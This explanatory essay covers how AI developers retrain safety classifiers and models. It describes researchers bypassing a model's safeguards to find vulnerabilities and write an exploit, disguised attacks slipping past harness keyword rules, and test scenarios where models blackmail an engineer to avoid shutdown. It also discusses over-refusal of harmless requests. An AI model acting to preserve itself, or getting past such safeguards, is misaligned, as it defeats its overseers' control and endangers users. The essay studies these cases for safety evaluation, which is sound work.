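Slightly more information is available about false positives. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories where they were rarest as of September, but gives no rate. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges users for biology requests that it blocks before Fable 5 produces any output. A student whose harmless question is blocked this way therefore pays for the classifier's mistake. The student may also struggle to report the mistake accurately, because the classifier reads files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message,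 and any of these could have triggered it.

Anthropic had almost no data on outcomes from misuse because it had blocked nearly everything, but it didn't need such data to tell that the requests it released were harmless. A doctor can tell that explaining a high white-cell count won't help anyone make a weapon, without seeing what patients do with the explanation. Anthropic had also said at the launch that it would look for false positives in the business traffic it retained for 30 days. Complaints, retained requests and expert comment are good sources of harmless questions that a classifier wrongly blocks. The revision narrowed Anthropic's safety margin and made the classifier more accurate, but it didn't test Anthropic's idea of which biology is harmful, because Anthropic had never thought that reading a blood test was dangerous.

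The line between dual-use and harmful work is harder to refine this way. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The wording of a request alone may not distinguish such a laboratory from an attacker, just as it may not distinguish a hired security tester from a criminal, so Anthropic has begun to check who is making the request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists models with looser biology safeguards, while the block stays in place for everyone else.

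### Blocking work the company thought was harmless

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier for a different reason. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

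Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same work to other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. This is counterfactual reasoning about harm, since Fable 5 would have given an attacker nothing that other models didn't already offer.

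Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, the day Anthropic described the new classifier, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

There is a reasonable case for the block, because even if the first people to use a way around a safeguard do nothing dangerous, the next might try it on something worse. But Anthropic judged this method minor and thought it reached no further than the margin. With its newest models switched off, the company also had a strong reason to fix whatever worried the government, whether or not it was harmful. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, so it is not evidence that the classifier would stop a different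 one. The false positives affect ordinary programmers.

Staff may also have to retrain a classifier even when the rule it applies hasn't changed. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow the discovery of easier ones. Each time a rival model improves, some vulnerabilities move from the first group to the second, and a classifier trained in June doesn't reflect what models released in August can do.

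By September, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity safety margin because the new model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. That count included only unintended blocks, so people whose harmless requests fell inside the wider margin may not have noticed an improvement.

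### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

Blocking a conversation with someone in distress may be as bad as answering carelessly, so the company has to change what the model says. OpenAI did this when it updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, some months after its reviews of the sycophancy failure. The update covered three categories: psychosis, mania and delusions; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

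For each category, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies, which it calls a taxonomy, and measured how often problems occurred. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then trained the model further and measured again. In one example, a user believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The retrained model tells him no outside force can do this, takes his fear seriously, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

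The table shows OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are and three measures of how far unsatisfactory replies fell. The last column is calculated from the published test scores.

| | Weekly users with signs | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated test, compared with August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | −39% | −65% | −89% |
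| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | −52% | −65% | −61% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | −42% | −80% | −94% |

OpenAI warns that its prevalence figures may change materially, since false positives can easily outnumber the real cases when a condition is this rare.

The size of the improvement depends on how OpenAI measured it. For emotional reliance, the three measures gave 42%, 80% and 94%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measures use the previous version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The three measures also don't cover the same conversations.

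The clinicians' figures may understate the improvement. They rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misgraded 15% of replies at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. Those errors would make a real fall in bad replies from 50% to 20% look like a fall from 50% to 29%, so a 60% improvement would appear to be 42%. But this calculation can't correct for disagreements about values.

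By contrast, the automated test may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases where its existing models weren't giving ideal replies. Imagine two equally good models that each fail one conversation in ten, but not the same ones. On a test containing only the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. So some of the rise in the mental health score, from 27% to 93%, may come from how OpenAI chose the cases. The estimates from live traffic avoid this problem, though they still measure replies against OpenAI's own taxonomies.

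OpenAI also reran its older tests. The new model did better in ten of the 11 older categories of forbidden content and slightly worse on extremism, where its score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On about 4,000 short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. With that many questions, chance alone would seldom produce a three-point rise. There is no obvious reason why work on responses to suicidal users would affect answers to trivia, and the update may have included other changes. OpenAI would not have known about the rise without rerunning the old test.

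The published safety scores measure only whether replies are unsafe, not how often ChatGPT now treats ordinary grief as an emergency or offers breathing exercises to a novelist writing a paranoid character. By contrast, Anthropic's biology announcement gave a figure for how much the change helped harmless users, but none for how many attackers the change missed.

Later work at OpenAI began to address over-caution. In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that become clear only over time. In its tests, replies in everyday chats stayed broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between versions with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for ordinary requests, such as those about recipes or homework, but an average over everyday chats would include few of the people most likely to suffer from a false alarm, who are those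 writing dark fiction or recently bereaved.

### Learning the case or learning the concept

Engineers who retrain a system on its failures may teach it to avoid only those failures. In the case of the man who found his former partner from her photos, staff could write 10,000 variations on his request, with different cities and street signs, and train the model until it refused them all. The model might still help the next man work out a woman's new workplace from her friends' posts. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, which means fitting the training examples so closely that what the model learns doesn't carry over to new ones.

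Anthropic ran into this problem with its models' own conduct. In 2025 it published tests using fictional scenarios in which a model could protect itself or reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests and the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

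| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More near-copies, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the second row, the model was trained on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting almost the same temptation as in the test, and it still gave in two thirds as often as before. It improved much more when the assistant in the examples explained its ethical reasoning. In the last row, the examples show a person facing the dilemma and the assistant only giving advice. These examples did not resemble the test, but they worked as well as a set of near-copies of it containing 28 times as much text.

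The models differed more on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies improved test scores but not audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of those compared. Training on near-copies also made the test unreliable for detecting the problem, so a company that saw the 1% and ran no audits would wrongly think it had fixed it.

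Reasons clearly mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, and when Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%. But reasons can't be the whole explanation, because training on the largest set of near-copies, which also included reasons, still led to worse audit results. The advice examples were also unlike the test, so the model couldn't do well by learning to recognise a familiar plot.

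Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they tested them mainly on small and medium-sized models. They also studied how a model behaves when it has an incentive to misbehave, which may differ from how it judges other people's requests. Still, their results suggest a better way to train on the stalking case. The training examples could explain why finding someone who is hiding puts them in danger, and could include violent relatives and vengeful employers as well as former partners. To test whether the model applies this reasoning more broadly, staff would need requests that don't involve photos.

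### Letting software make the repairs

Engineers can't rewrite a constitution every time users change their habits, so researchers have tried to correct classifiers' verdicts automatically. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and add a small program that reads its internal activity. The program estimates the chance that each verdict conflicts with the company's written policy, and reverses the verdict if that chance is above 50%. It uses separate estimates for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" lets harmful content through, while a wrong "unsafe" blocks harmless content.

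Across three classifiers and two datasets, this program caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe material the classifiers had missed. The effect on harmless material varied. With one classifier, agreement with the policy rose from 79% to 92%, but the share of harmless items blocked also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%.

The same estimates can show that traffic is changing. Sandoval and Topcu gradually added a new category of harm, such as disinformation, to the stream of requests until an alarm went off. The software then obtained up to four batches of 300 labels and updated the small program. It accepted an update if the system came within five percentage points of its earlier performance on both kinds of error. It accepted 79 updates in 100 such episodes.

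Only 44 of those 79 updates improved recall on held-out data, meaning cases not used in the update. The median change was 1.4 percentage points, while each measurement had a standard error of three to seven points. If the updates had done nothing and measurement errors were equally likely to be positive or negative, about 40 of the 79 would still have looked like improvements. The 79 updates are therefore good evidence that the system stayed within its tolerance, but the 44 higher recall scores are weak evidence that the updates made it better.

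Sandoval and Topcu found a different weakness when they introduced new harms one after another. After each accepted repair, the software began counting the new harm as normal traffic. In the longest sequence, attacks made up more than half of the traffic it counted as normal. Two later kinds of attack, one of them fraud, set off no alarm, so the software collected no labels for them and couldn't detect whether they were doing damage. All of these attacks were simulated, and a language model supplied the labels by applying the written policy. The loop can therefore bring a classifier closer to that model's reading of a policy, but it can't detect errors in the policy itself.

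Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, let software revise a model's *harness*, a layer of rules and prompts that checks requests and guides the model's answers. In each round, a second model reads some recent failures and proposes one change. The software keeps the change only if it reduces either harmful answers or refusals of benign requests on a separate set of development prompts without increasing the other, though refusals may rise by up to two points.

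The second model made 11 distinct proposals. Fixed limits ruled out five, mostly for wording that weakened safety, and the development prompts ruled out four more. The first of the two accepted changes was an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5 not to refuse requests on general legal grounds unless they fell under a list of serious harms. It cut refusals of benign requests from 33.3% to 26.7%, or from 10 to 8 out of 30, going by the paper's description of the prompts. The second change reduced harmful answers on the same prompts from 1.1% to zero, a difference of one answer.

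On new prompts, however, harmful requests succeeded 2.7% of the time with the revised harness and never without it. Most of the list's omissions did no damage, but it also left out political misinformation, and Haiku wrote some because it interpreted the new instruction as allowing it. None of the failures in the loop had involved misinformation, so the software had no examples on which to base a safeguard. The second accepted change began "For benchmark tool-use tasks" because the model that wrote it had been given only benchmark failures.

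The instructions also transferred badly to GPT-5.3-Codex. It had refused no benign requests without them, so they could not improve that rate, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. With only 150 test prompts, these differences could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues later required each change to pass on both models, and on 290 new prompts a revised harness was at least as safe as using no harness.

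When its keyword rules found nothing suspicious, that version of the harness told the model so and encouraged it to finish the task. Lightly disguised attacks got past the rules, so the model was encouraged to complete those too. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of disguised harmful tasks with the harness and none without it. Rewording the encouragement fixed this, but the model then refused more benign tasks.

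### What to check before trusting a revision

A company that revises a classifier or model needs test cases it didn't use in the revision. Variations on the original incident aren't enough, as Kutasov and colleagues' near-copies show. Some of the cases should come from people who know the rule but haven't read the incident reports, and some should differ from the incident in everything except the harm. Once engineers have trained the system on a case, they can use it to check whether the system still handles that case correctly, but not whether it handles new ones correctly.

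Staff should also rerun old cases, including past incidents and successful appeals, and check the individual results as well as the total. On the first set of test prompts for GPT-5.3-Codex, Khan and colleagues' harness fixed 4 answers and made 10 others worse. The overall rate of harmful answers alone would not have revealed the 4 improvements. It could also fall when there are 11 fixes and 10 new failures, which matters if the new failures are more dangerous.

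Both kinds of error should be measured, and Anthropic could do this for Fable 5's biology classifier without learning any outcomes. It could run a month of retained requests through the old and new versions and find those on which they disagree. If biologists read 300 randomly chosen requests that were newly allowed and found none that the rules restrict, Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% were mistakes. Since the update released about 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks, there could still be eight or nine mistakes per 1,000 fallbacks. Truly dangerous requests are too rare for such a sample to contain many, so Anthropic would also need a test set written by experts. If the classifier caught all of 3,000 independent requests of this kind, its miss rate on similar ones would probably be below 0.1%.

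The same replay would show how many harmless coding requests the June cybersecurity classifier newly blocked. Programmers could then compare that number with the benefit of stopping a technique that, according to Anthropic, had exposed nothing dangerous.

The company should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Khan and colleagues' software at first rejected the instruction that cut refusals. A technical error had removed one prompt from the new version's test, so its one harmful answer in 89 looked worse than the old version's one in 90. Khan and colleagues then changed the test to compare only prompts that both versions had answered, and the instruction passed. The correction was sensible, but it let through an instruction that later seems to have done harm. They kept both decisions in a public log, so others can judge whether the change was fair.
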